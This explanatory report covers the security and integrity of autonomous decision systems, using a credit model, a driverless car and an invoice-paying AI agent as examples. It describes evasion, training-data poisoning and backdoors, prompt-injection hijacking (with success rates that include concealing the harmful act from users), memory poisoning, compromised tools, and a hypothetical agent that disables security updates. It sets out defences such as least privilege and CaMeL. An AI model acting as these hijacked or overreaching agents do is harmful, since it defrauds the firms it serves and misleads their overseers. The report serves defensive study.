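# Security, explainability and algorithmic integrity in autonomous decision systems

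## What are autonomous decision systems, and what has to be assured about them?

An autonomous decision system is a computer system whose output takes effect without a person reviewing each decision. Examples include software that refuses a loan application and software that brakes a driverless car. Many of these systems use artificial intelligence (AI), but they don't have to. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of instructions for how a computer should accomplish a task. A benefits office that uses a two-line rule to stop payments has automated its decisions as fully as one that uses a neural network. Material on algorithm auditing from the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, lists vehicles, medical treatment, employment and finance among the fields where algorithms now operate, often in real time and with minimal human intervention.

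Whether a system is autonomous depends on what happens to its output. US law defines AI as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, and the same software can produce any of these. "This applicant has a 31% chance of defaulting" is a prediction. It becomes a recommendation if a loan officer sees the figure with the word "refuse" beside it. If the software sends the refusal letter itself, the output is a decision, even though the program is unchanged. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an officer with ten seconds per file may accept whatever recommendation is on the screen.

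### Three examples

Three imaginary examples, much simpler than real systems, show the range of autonomous decision systems: a model that scores people for credit, a driverless car, and an AI agent that reads and pays invoices.

The credit model takes in an applicant's record. Say that the record holds the number of missed payments in the past two years (m), debt as a fraction of yearly income (d) and years at the current address (y). The lender's developers did not choose the scoring rule by hand. They gave a training program the records of past borrowers, marked to show who had defaulted, and the program adjusted a handful of numbers until the predictions fitted those records as well as it could make them. The product is a trained model, and the adjusted numbers are its weights. Suppose that training ended with this:

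z = −3 + 0.8m + 4d − 0.1y

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line turns any value of z into a number between 0 and 1. An applicant with one missed payment, debts at 40% of income and two years at the same address gets z = −0.8, which gives a 31% chance of default. If the lender refuses every applicant whose chance of default is above 20%, the model and the cut-off together make a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes (here "lend" and "refuse"). A refusal takes effect when the letter goes out. A credit officer can reverse it, but only if the applicant complains and someone reviews the case. A benefits agency could use the same sort of model to find overpayments. The agency's demand for repayment would then take effect, and an appeal body might have to reverse it.

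Real models can have billions of weights, which limits what inspection can find. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper about tampering with models, contrasts them with conventional software, where developers write explicit instructions. Security tools can flag an altered line of code, but a training record planted by an attacker leaves no such line because its influence is spread through the weights.

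A driverless car takes in camera images and distance readings from radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Classifiers label what is in view as, for example, a pedestrian, a cyclist or a drifting plastic bag. Other software estimates where each will move, picks a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. The decision takes effect within a fraction of a second, and nobody can reverse it. A passenger or remote operator may be able to stop the car afterwards, and the company can withdraw a faulty software version from the whole fleet, but these measures only affect later decisions.

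A language model is a trained model that predicts what text is likely to follow a given text, and it builds whole replies by repeating this step. On its own it produces only text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that the surrounding software runs when the model's output requests them, for example to open the mailbox, look up a purchase order or submit a payment. In the invoice system, when an invoice arrives by email, the model outputs a request for the matching purchase order. The software fetches the order and adds it to the text, and the model continues from there until it outputs a request to pay €4,200, which the software passes to the bank. The firm's finance staff can cancel the transfer until the bank settles it. After that, getting the money back depends on the bank or the recipient's goodwill.

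In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say the important difference between agents and earlier generative models is the ability to act, because an agent directly affects its surroundings and the systems it connects to. A second difference matters for security. The model receives a firm's instructions and a supplier's invoice as one run of text, so if a fraudster hides a sentence in the invoice, the model can follow it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

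The harder a decision is to undo, the more the system's operator has to know before it takes effect. A lender with a working appeals process can discover some of its errors when applicants appeal, but the operator of an autonomous car cannot responsibly wait for a crash to learn that the brakes are faulty.

### Security, algorithmic integrity and explainability

Security means protecting a system's decisions and data from people who try to change, steal or block them. Specialists usually divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For AI, Banerjee and Aarne take confidentiality to mean keeping weights and training data secret, integrity to mean keeping the model, its data and its infrastructure free of tampering, and availability to mean keeping the service running.

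Suppose an intruder uses a credit officer's stolen password to open the table where finished scores wait for the lending software, and changes the 31% to 17%, so the lender makes the loan. Security has failed, but the model worked properly. It computed 31% from accurate records with a sound formula, and the lender can still show, input by input, how it reached that score. Rerunning the calculation is one way to discover the edit. A thief who only copied the applicants' records would breach security without changing any decision.

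Some official usage of "security" is broader. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public about the security of AI agents and included three sources of risk: hostile data, insecure models, and models whose actions harm security with no attacker involved. The third stretches the ordinary meaning of "security". If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier because its model reads tables badly, better protection against attackers will not help, because the fault lies in how the system decides.

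That fault comes under algorithmic integrity, a term with no single agreed definition. A second mishap at the lender illustrates the disagreement. A developer preparing the credit model for release enters the last weight as +0.1 instead of the trained value of −0.1, and the approval committee signs off that version. An applicant with no missed payments, debts at 30% of income and eight years at one address should score 7%, but she scores 27% and the lender refuses her. Nobody broke in, and the model in use matches the approved file exactly. The lender can also truthfully explain that her eight years at one address counted against her.

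Whether the model has lost its integrity depends on the definition. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, which the model satisfies because the committee authorised the mistake. Lee's *AI Integrity* (2026), a working paper with the same title from a Geneva organisation that promotes the idea, instead requires the path from evidence to conclusion to be transparent, consistent and auditable. It expressly leaves aside whether the answer is correct, so a backwards weight that the lender applies to everybody and shows to any auditor would probably satisfy this definition too. The weight would fail the older and broader definition in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021), which ties the integrity of algorithms to reliability, legality, fairness and regulatory compliance.

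Official documents use "integrity" in different senses. Lee finds that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "system integrity" chiefly to mean protection against unauthorised access and data manipulation. In NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, on Lee's reading, "data integrity" refers to accurate and complete training data, while a 2019 document from the engineers' association IEEE uses "integrity" for the professional ethics of practitioners. A slide by Vassilev, a NIST researcher, reproduces the NIST framework's attributes of trustworthy AI, which include security and explainability but not algorithmic integrity. The nearest entry is "valid and reliable".

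For people affected by a decision, the most useful definition of integrity has two requirements. The approved model must make the decision, unaltered and using sound data, and someone must have shown that its rule is correct for that use. The narrow definitions omit the second requirement, but an applicant refused in error is no better off because the model was approved. The 2021 definition includes it, but also covers so much of the law that "integrity" comes to mean everything one might want from an algorithm. Engineers can check the first requirement by comparing the running model and its inputs with approved versions, but to check the second they must measure how the rule performs on real cases.

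Explainability is the degree to which the reasons for a decision can be stated accurately and understood by the person who needs them. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) describes the field as techniques that let a wide range of people understand why or how an algorithmic system reached a decision. It separates models that are interpretable by design, like the three-weight formula, from models that need an explanation added afterwards. It also distinguishes explainability from transparency, which mostly takes the form of technical documentation. A lender could publish a long technical manual, and a refused applicant might still not know what to do differently.

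Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network of several million weights. In tests on past borrowers, the new model predicts defaults more accurately, and its access controls hold. It refuses an applicant who is also a bad risk according to the lender's best available evidence, so the refusal is correct in the sense that a judgement about risk can be. If the applicant asks why he was refused, the lender could print the weights, but he would not be able to interpret them. It could write "insufficient credit history", which he would understand, but this may have had little to do with the result. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision, and the lender has none for this refusal that a layman could follow.

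The three properties often fail together. If the intruder with the stolen password had flipped the sign of that last weight instead of overwriting one score, the applicant with eight years at her address would have received the same 27% and the same letter. The lender would then have lost both security and algorithmic integrity, and no one could tell from the letter alone which of the two mishaps had occurred.

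### What people mean by a framework

Documents called "frameworks" serve quite different purposes, and a firm, such as the one with the invoice agent, can satisfy one of them while ignoring the rest.

A threat list would set out what attackers might try. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft for NIST by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The bulletin announcing the draft on 9 November (NIST, 2026) focused on attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December. The draft also covers countermeasures, but its main purpose is to provide a common vocabulary on which other standards can build.

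The firm would turn to a control catalogue for safeguards. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) is a project to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. Each overlay is a selection of controls for one kind of use, and the components to protect include training data, model weights and configuration settings. NIST proposes five overlays, which cover generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The credit model would come under predictive models and the invoice agent under single agents. None of the five is specifically about vehicles. In October 2026, NIST still said the project "will develop" the overlays.

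The "Super Intelligence" in that title, or "SI", is the term that new US government documents must now use instead of "AI" under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). But the order keeps the statutory definition of AI, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

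Management standards cover who in an organisation answers for a risk, how often the risk is reviewed and which records staff keep. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance with a similar role, and NIST (2026), in slides for a January workshop, described its purpose as better management of risks to individuals, organisations and society. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Good management makes errors more likely to be found but guarantees nothing about a particular model, so the lender's approval committee could have kept complete records and still approved the backwards weight.

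An assurance case, by contrast, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is acceptable for one use, such as an agent paying known suppliers up to €5,000. Laws such as the EU AI Act differ from all of these because a regulator or a court can impose consequences on a firm that breaks them, even if the firm has argued that its system is acceptable.

Some documents don't fit neatly into any of these kinds. Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task needs), validated deployment, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. They caution that the practices and evidence behind the principles vary considerably in maturity, and that work on groups of agents and on agents' supply chains is still at the research stage. They also find that responsibility is spread across model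 developers, the firms that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that no single party can ensure that an agent is reliable and secure. A firm that uses an agent to pay its invoices probably did not train the language model and may not own the computers that run it, so other companies hold some of the evidence the firm needs.

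## What must a security framework defend against, and with which controls?

An attacker who wants to change an automated decision can alter the case that the system judges, the data that trained the model, the text that the model takes as instructions, or the software around it. The March 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy listed evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for both predictive and generative models, and misuse for generative models only. Evasion means altering an input so that the model judges it wrongly. Privacy attacks extract information, such as details about people in the training data, and misuse means using a model for a purpose that its developer forbids. Neither has to change a decision. The November 2026 draft in the same series has, according to NIST's bulletin, a new index of attacks on agents, whose memory and tools give attackers entry points that a credit model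 doesn't have.

### Altered inputs

Evasion is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each feature of a case by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the lender's credit model had 1,000 features instead of three, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight was either 0.02 or −0.02. An applicant scores z = −0.8, which means a 31% chance of default and a refusal. To bring the score down, he lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each feature that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change takes 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 off the score, and all of them push the same way:

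change in z = −(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05) = −1.0

His score is now −1.8, which the model converts to a 14% chance of default. The lender's cut-off is 20%, so he gets the loan, although no feature moved by more than a twentieth of its scale. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000). A developer who tests the model with random noise therefore learns very little about how well it would resist an attack.

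The total grows with the number of features, which is a problem for driverless cars because a camera image consists of millions of numbers. A neural network is not linear, but it behaves almost linearly for small enough changes, so the same calculation applies approximately.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker controls every feature and knows the sign of every weight, or can work it out by submitting many slightly different applications and watching the score. Range checks on the inputs would not stop him, because each altered value is still plausible. The lender gets more protection from collecting the figures directly from banks and credit agencies. If the applicant controls only 50 of the 1,000 features, the same attack moves his score by 0.05 and he is still refused. Someone at the roadside can't directly edit the pixels in a car's camera image. He can put a sticker on a road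 sign, but distance, angle and weather change what the camera records.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. A fraud ring could poison the credit model without breaking into anything, by taking out small loans under a distinctive pattern of application details and repaying them. When the lender retrained on its own records, the model would learn that the pattern is safe. With language models, researchers worry most about backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A model with a backdoor can therefore pass every ordinary test.

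Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more data, so on that assumption the attacker needs more poisoned documents as models grow, and the attack becomes impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would still be enough as models grow. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained the largest on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

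The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, so that a model might learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller model sizes and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. It counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, by more than 50.

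The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, so the percentage did not reliably predict success. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

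These results support only limited conclusions for a firm with an invoice agent. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it doesn't lead to theft. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the later rounds that commercial models go through. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

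*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses both points. It describes three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens that included poisoned documents. Each model then went through the usual later training on clean data (example conversations, preferred answers, and tasks with checkable results) until it could operate a computer through typed commands. The paper reports that the backdoors survived. This experiment is much closer to the danger for a payment agent, though the models are far smaller than the ones a firm would buy.

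An attacker can publish 250 web pages cheaply, but can't be sure that a developer will collect them or that the developer's filters will let them through. A firm that buys the finished model can't check whether either happened, so it has to rely on its supplier.

### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection takes less patience than poisoning, and anyone who can send an email can try it. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the instruction arrives in material the agent reads, such as an invoice, and hijacking when it makes the agent carry out the attacker's task.

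In January 2025, NIST published a test of agent hijacking in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task from its user and encounters text planted to redirect it to a harmful one. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

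The strongest attack that came with the suite succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI then worked with specialists from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on held-out workspace tasks, where the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases. Because the model had not changed, the increase came entirely from better attacks. The 11% had mostly measured how well the model resisted attacks that were already public. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although they were not designed for them.

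Repetition helped the attackers too. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with a single attempt to 80% when CAISI allowed 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The average reached only 80% because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, and the attackers still failed at some after many attempts.

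Those figures are old for this field, and public competitions have since tested newer models against far more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants against 22 models. Planted instructions led to breaches of confidentiality at a rate of 29.8%, compared with 7.8% for instructions participants typed directly to the model.

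*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition that focused on planted instructions. The company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and government institutes. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and keep its final reply to the user free of any sign that something was wrong. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

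CAISI's 81% hijacking rate is not directly comparable with the competition's rates of a few per cent. CAISI's figure is the success rate of one finished attack, while the competition's rates divide successes by all attempts, including those that participants tried and abandoned. Another test in the competition study gives a closer comparison. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had worked against at least one model and tried them on every model. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. The best models had improved, then, but a well-prepared attacker could still expect to hijack many of the others about half the time.

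The rates may also overstate the danger, because participants saw the whole conversation before the point where their text went in and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real fraudster would have to guess much of this, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a fraudster can send many invoices. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 of them would give a 39% chance of at least one success. Independence is a strong assumption, as the CAISI repetitions suggest, but during the competition successes continued at a roughly steady rate against every model.

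Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. The newer rounds include attempts to trigger unintended financial transactions. A firm choosing a model now should ask for the newer results, because the published rates describe models from 2025.

### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice agent, falsely claiming that a supplier has changed banks. The agent makes no payment that day but saves the new account number. Three weeks later the supplier sends a genuine invoice, and the agent looks up its note and pays the fraudster. A filter that examines the invoice finds nothing wrong with it, and an investigator has to go back three weeks to find the cause.

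*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. It also found that agents that save and retrieve notes freely do better on long tasks, but that these habits make them easier to poison.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one study in which false entries got into one model's memory up to 99.8% of the time. Once an agent had retrieved such an entry, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases. Multiplying these figures would not give an overall success rate, because the agent also has to retrieve the false entry at the right moment, and because results for the whole chain depended strongly on the model and the software that managed its memory.

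*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) questions much of the earlier work. Some attacks assumed the attacker could write to the memory directly or log in as the user, but anyone with that much access has easier ways to steal. Another had to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. The attack route that matters for the invoice agent is through ordinary incoming documents, and researchers had studied it least.

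### Compromised tools and suppliers

An agent also depends on software that other firms write. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case much like the invoice agent. A firm lets an agent approve purchases and deal with vendors. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, when the agent starts work. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets him alter contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions. Security specialists call the agent in such a case a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program made to use its authority for someone who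 has none.

The agencies describe several ways for a bad component to get in. An attacker can publish a tool under a name that closely resembles a legitimate tool's. A tool the firm has approved can later download new code. Attackers can also exploit the descriptions that tools provide to the model, because models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An attacker who steals the secret key that identifies the agent to the bank does not need to touch the software at all.

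### What the control lists recommend

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Some of these risks involve no attacker. For example, an agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies give more than a hundred recommendations, grouped by whether a team is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent. In general, they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Letting an agent pay €4,200 on its own arguably goes against this advice.

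NIST's control overlays are at an earlier stage. When NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026, its page offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The lender could start from the outline, but NIST had not yet published a draft of the single-agent overlay, which the invoice firm needs.

The six agencies also refer readers to two other documents. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, from a volunteer group that works on software security, is a list of risks that helps teams notice what they have overlooked. The European standard EN 304 223, from the standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, which buyers can write into contracts. The agencies warn that older lists, including OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for language models, may miss attacks that only affect agents.

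The lists mostly agree where they overlap. The six agencies, the ten principles in the Singapore Consensus, and the incident practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 (as described in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*) all call for least privilege and a way to stop an agent. Most of the six agencies' recommendations fall under eight controls: identity, least privilege, isolation, supplier checks, human approval, logging, shutdown and recovery.

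### The controls applied to the invoice agent

Identity means that the agent has its own cryptographic keys instead of using a finance clerk's, so the bank and the firm can tell who made a request. The agencies want credentials that expire quickly and a fresh check before each sensitive action. In another of their hypothetical cases, an agent keeps relying on a permission it received at start-up long after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

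Least privilege does the most to limit the loss. The firm can let the agent read one mailbox, look up purchase orders, and request payments of up to €5,000 to accounts already in the supplier register. The payment software has to enforce these limits, because a hijacked model may not follow limits written in its instructions. If the software refuses accounts outside the register, a hidden instruction to pay one fails whatever the model outputs. A dishonest supplier already in the register can still collect on a false invoice, so the invoice must also match a purchase order.

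Isolation limits what each part of the system can reach. For example, one program could read the invoice and pass on only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, while a separate program, which never sees the invoice text, prepares the payment. Some designs enforce this separation outside the model. The supplier checks are more familiar: an approved list of tools with fixed versions, a record of each product's components, and a signature on the model file showing that nobody has changed it since release.

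| Attack | Controls that can prevent it | Controls that limit or reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|
| An altered invoice image makes the agent misread the amount or account | Comparison with the purchase order and supplier register | Payment limit; human approval of mismatches |
| A phrase in an invoice sets off a backdoor in the model | Supplier checks on training data | Payment limit; approval of new bank details |
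| An invoice contains a hidden instruction | A model with a low hijacking rate; isolation of invoice text from the payment tool | Least privilege; human approval |
| A false note about bank details enters the agent's memory | No bank details in memory; a recorded source for every note | Logs of changes to memory; restoring an earlier copy |
| An attacker takes over a tool | Approved tools and versions; separate credentials for each tool | Isolation; withdrawal of credentials |
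| A thief copies the agent's keys | Keys that expire quickly; a fresh check for each payment | Withdrawal of credentials; bank alerts |

The right-hand column lists least privilege, or the payment limit that implements it, for both the backdoor and the hidden instruction because it works even when nobody has noticed the attack. Backdoors and hidden instructions are hard to detect because attackers design them to be missed, but refusing an account number that isn't in the register takes only a simple comparison.

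Prevention will sometimes fail, so the firm needs records of what the agent did and a way to stop it. The agencies recommend keeping logs where the agent can't write to them, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Someone still needs to read the logs critically, because the confused deputy's entries look normal. Switching off one computer may not stop an agent that can reach several services. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, and the workshop report lists withdrawing credentials as an area that needs more attention. The firm should know in advance how to cancel every key the agent holds.

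Recovering money is harder than recovering files. The firm can restore yesterday's copy of the agent's memory, but it can't undo a settled payment. It can hold the first payment to any changed account for a day or two to give itself time to respond. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response for AI and to write further guidance for agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Workshop participants warned that attacks and failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a reason to make the delay automatic.

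### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve a payment before it goes out deliberately removes the system's autonomy for that payment. Without any such approvals, a firm has no protection when its other controls fail, but a firm that sends every invoice to a clerk gains little from the agent.

The six agencies recommend that the firm classify actions by their impact, their likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them, and require approval where an error would be expensive. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could classify its own fraudulent payment as routine.

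A change of bank details is a better trigger for approval than the amount alone, since most of the attacks in the table have to redirect money to an account the firm doesn't know. Such changes are also rare enough for a clerk to take each one seriously and telephone the supplier on a number already on file. A limit based only on the amount is easy to get around. If approval starts at €5,000, a fraudster can ask for €4,200 or send three smaller invoices.

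The information shown to the clerk is just as important. The approval screen should take the payee, account number and amount from the payment request itself and show the supplier's registered account beside them. If the clerk sees only the agent's own summary, a hijacked agent can report that it has paid the usual supplier when it has done something else. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, when Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, its final reply also met the criteria for concealment about 53% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 24%.

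The agencies suggest saving human time by having several agents approve moderately important actions, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. Evidence from the competition suggests that approval by several agents is weaker protection than it sounds. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44–81% of the time, and one family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models. The same poisoned invoice can therefore fool two agents that read it, even if they come from different companies. A second agent adds more protection if it never sees the invoice and only checks the payment against the purchase order, but ordinary software can also do that check.

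### Which controls have evidence behind them?

The six agencies give no measurements of how much any of their recommendations reduces hijacking or fraud. They acknowledge that methods for testing agents are immature and say the gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Most of the recommendations rest on expert judgement and long experience with other software.

The choice of model is the exception. Under the same competition rules, Claude Opus 4.5 was hijacked at about one seventeenth the rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A firm could not have guessed this from the models' general capability, because Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically non-significant relation between scores on a difficult science test and resistance to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to help users learn the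 risks of models they might adopt. Security testing is therefore one of the few supplier checks that give firms useful measurements, provided that the tests are recent and the attackers have adapted to the model.

Changes to the model itself have worked less consistently. Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Letting Kimi K2 reason before it answered reduced the attack success rate only from 35% to 30%. On filters that try to recognise malicious text, Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks got past defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows how that can happen. A filter's measured benefit applies only to the attacks in the test, and a competent attacker will use different ones.

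The case for least privilege and isolation doesn't depend on experiments. If the payment software really does refuse unknown accounts, a hijacked agent can't pay one. But the firm has to test its own installation to find out whether the permissions are set correctly, whether a clerk has widened them to clear a backlog, and whether another tool offers a way around them. For instance, it can instruct the agent to make forbidden payments and check that each one fails.

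Human approval can't be shown to work by logic alone, because people make mistakes. The competitions also give no rate at which clerks would catch a hijacked agent, because no clerk stood between the agent and the payment. A firm could measure this rate itself at little cost by occasionally adding false changes of bank details to the approval queue and counting how many its clerks stop.

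## Can a system be designed so that its decisions stay within set bounds?

Least privilege puts a fixed limit on what a hijacked agent can do, because ordinary software enforces the limit. Filters and training are meant to make a model recognise or resist attacks, but they set no such limit.

### Why filters and training give no guarantee

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence. Typically, a program proposed an attack, scored the defended system's response and used the score to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also tried to break defences in an online competition.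 Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

Adapted attacks usually succeeded, whatever the type of defence. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and another marks the text to show which parts to trust. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

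These attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests they could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster may lack these advantages. But the human participants, who got much less feedback, also succeeded in every scenario they tried. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but to guarantee that decisions stay within set bounds, the designer has to limit what the system can do even after an attacker has fooled the model.

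### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design for agents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how its parts work together. A language model called the planner sees the user's request, but none of the emails or documents the agent will handle. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out every step of the task. A separate language model called the reader, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted material and returns it in a fixed format. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

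For the invoice agent, a clerk might ask the system to pay the latest invoice if it matches its purchase order. The planner could write this:

```
invoice  = latest_email("invoices")
order_no = reader("purchase order number", invoice)
claimed  = reader("amount due", invoice)
order    = find_order(order_no)
account  = find_account(order.supplier)
if claimed == order.amount:
    pay(account, order.amount)
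```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send €4,200 to a fraudster's account. The instruction reaches the reader but not the planner. It may corrupt the reader's output, but the reader can return only an order number and an amount. The program never takes an account number from the invoice, so the fraudster can't redirect the payment this way.

The separation doesn't protect the values themselves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers an email and has access to private notes. A hidden instruction makes the reader quote the notes in its draft, and the program sends the draft as planned. The attacker obtains the notes without adding a tool call.

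CaMeL attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Security researchers call this information-flow tracking. If private notes are among the inputs to an answer, the answer is marked private too. Before each tool call, CaMeL's interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call based on its details and these records. A policy can therefore stop the agent from emailing private text to an outsider. It would also stop a legitimate reply if the notes were among its inputs, because the interpreter tracks the sources of values and doesn't evaluate their content.

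The invoice program has the same difficulty. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) describe the default policy as refusing any tool call whose arguments contain untrusted data, directly or indirectly. The account and amount come from the firm's own records, but the order number used to find those records came from the email, so a strict policy would refuse every payment. The firm could write a narrower policy that accepts an account from the supplier register and an amount from the purchase order even if an email selected the order. An attacker could then point the agent to a different open order and make the firm pay a genuine supplier too early. This loss would be much smaller than a payment to a thief, but the firm has to decide whether to accept it.

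### What the protection costs

CaMeL's protection makes agents less useful, though measurements of how much less vary widely. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, cite CaMeL's original evaluation, in which it completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) later retested CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, also retested CaMeL.

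| Test of CaMeL | Tasks | Policy checks | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation, cited by Tallam and Miller | AgentDojo | Default | 67% |
| Garby and colleagues | 16 banking tasks, three runs each | Off | 67% and 71% |
| Garby and colleagues | The same | On | 38% with both models |
| *SecureClaw* | All 97 AgentDojo tasks | Released version, adapted | 30% |

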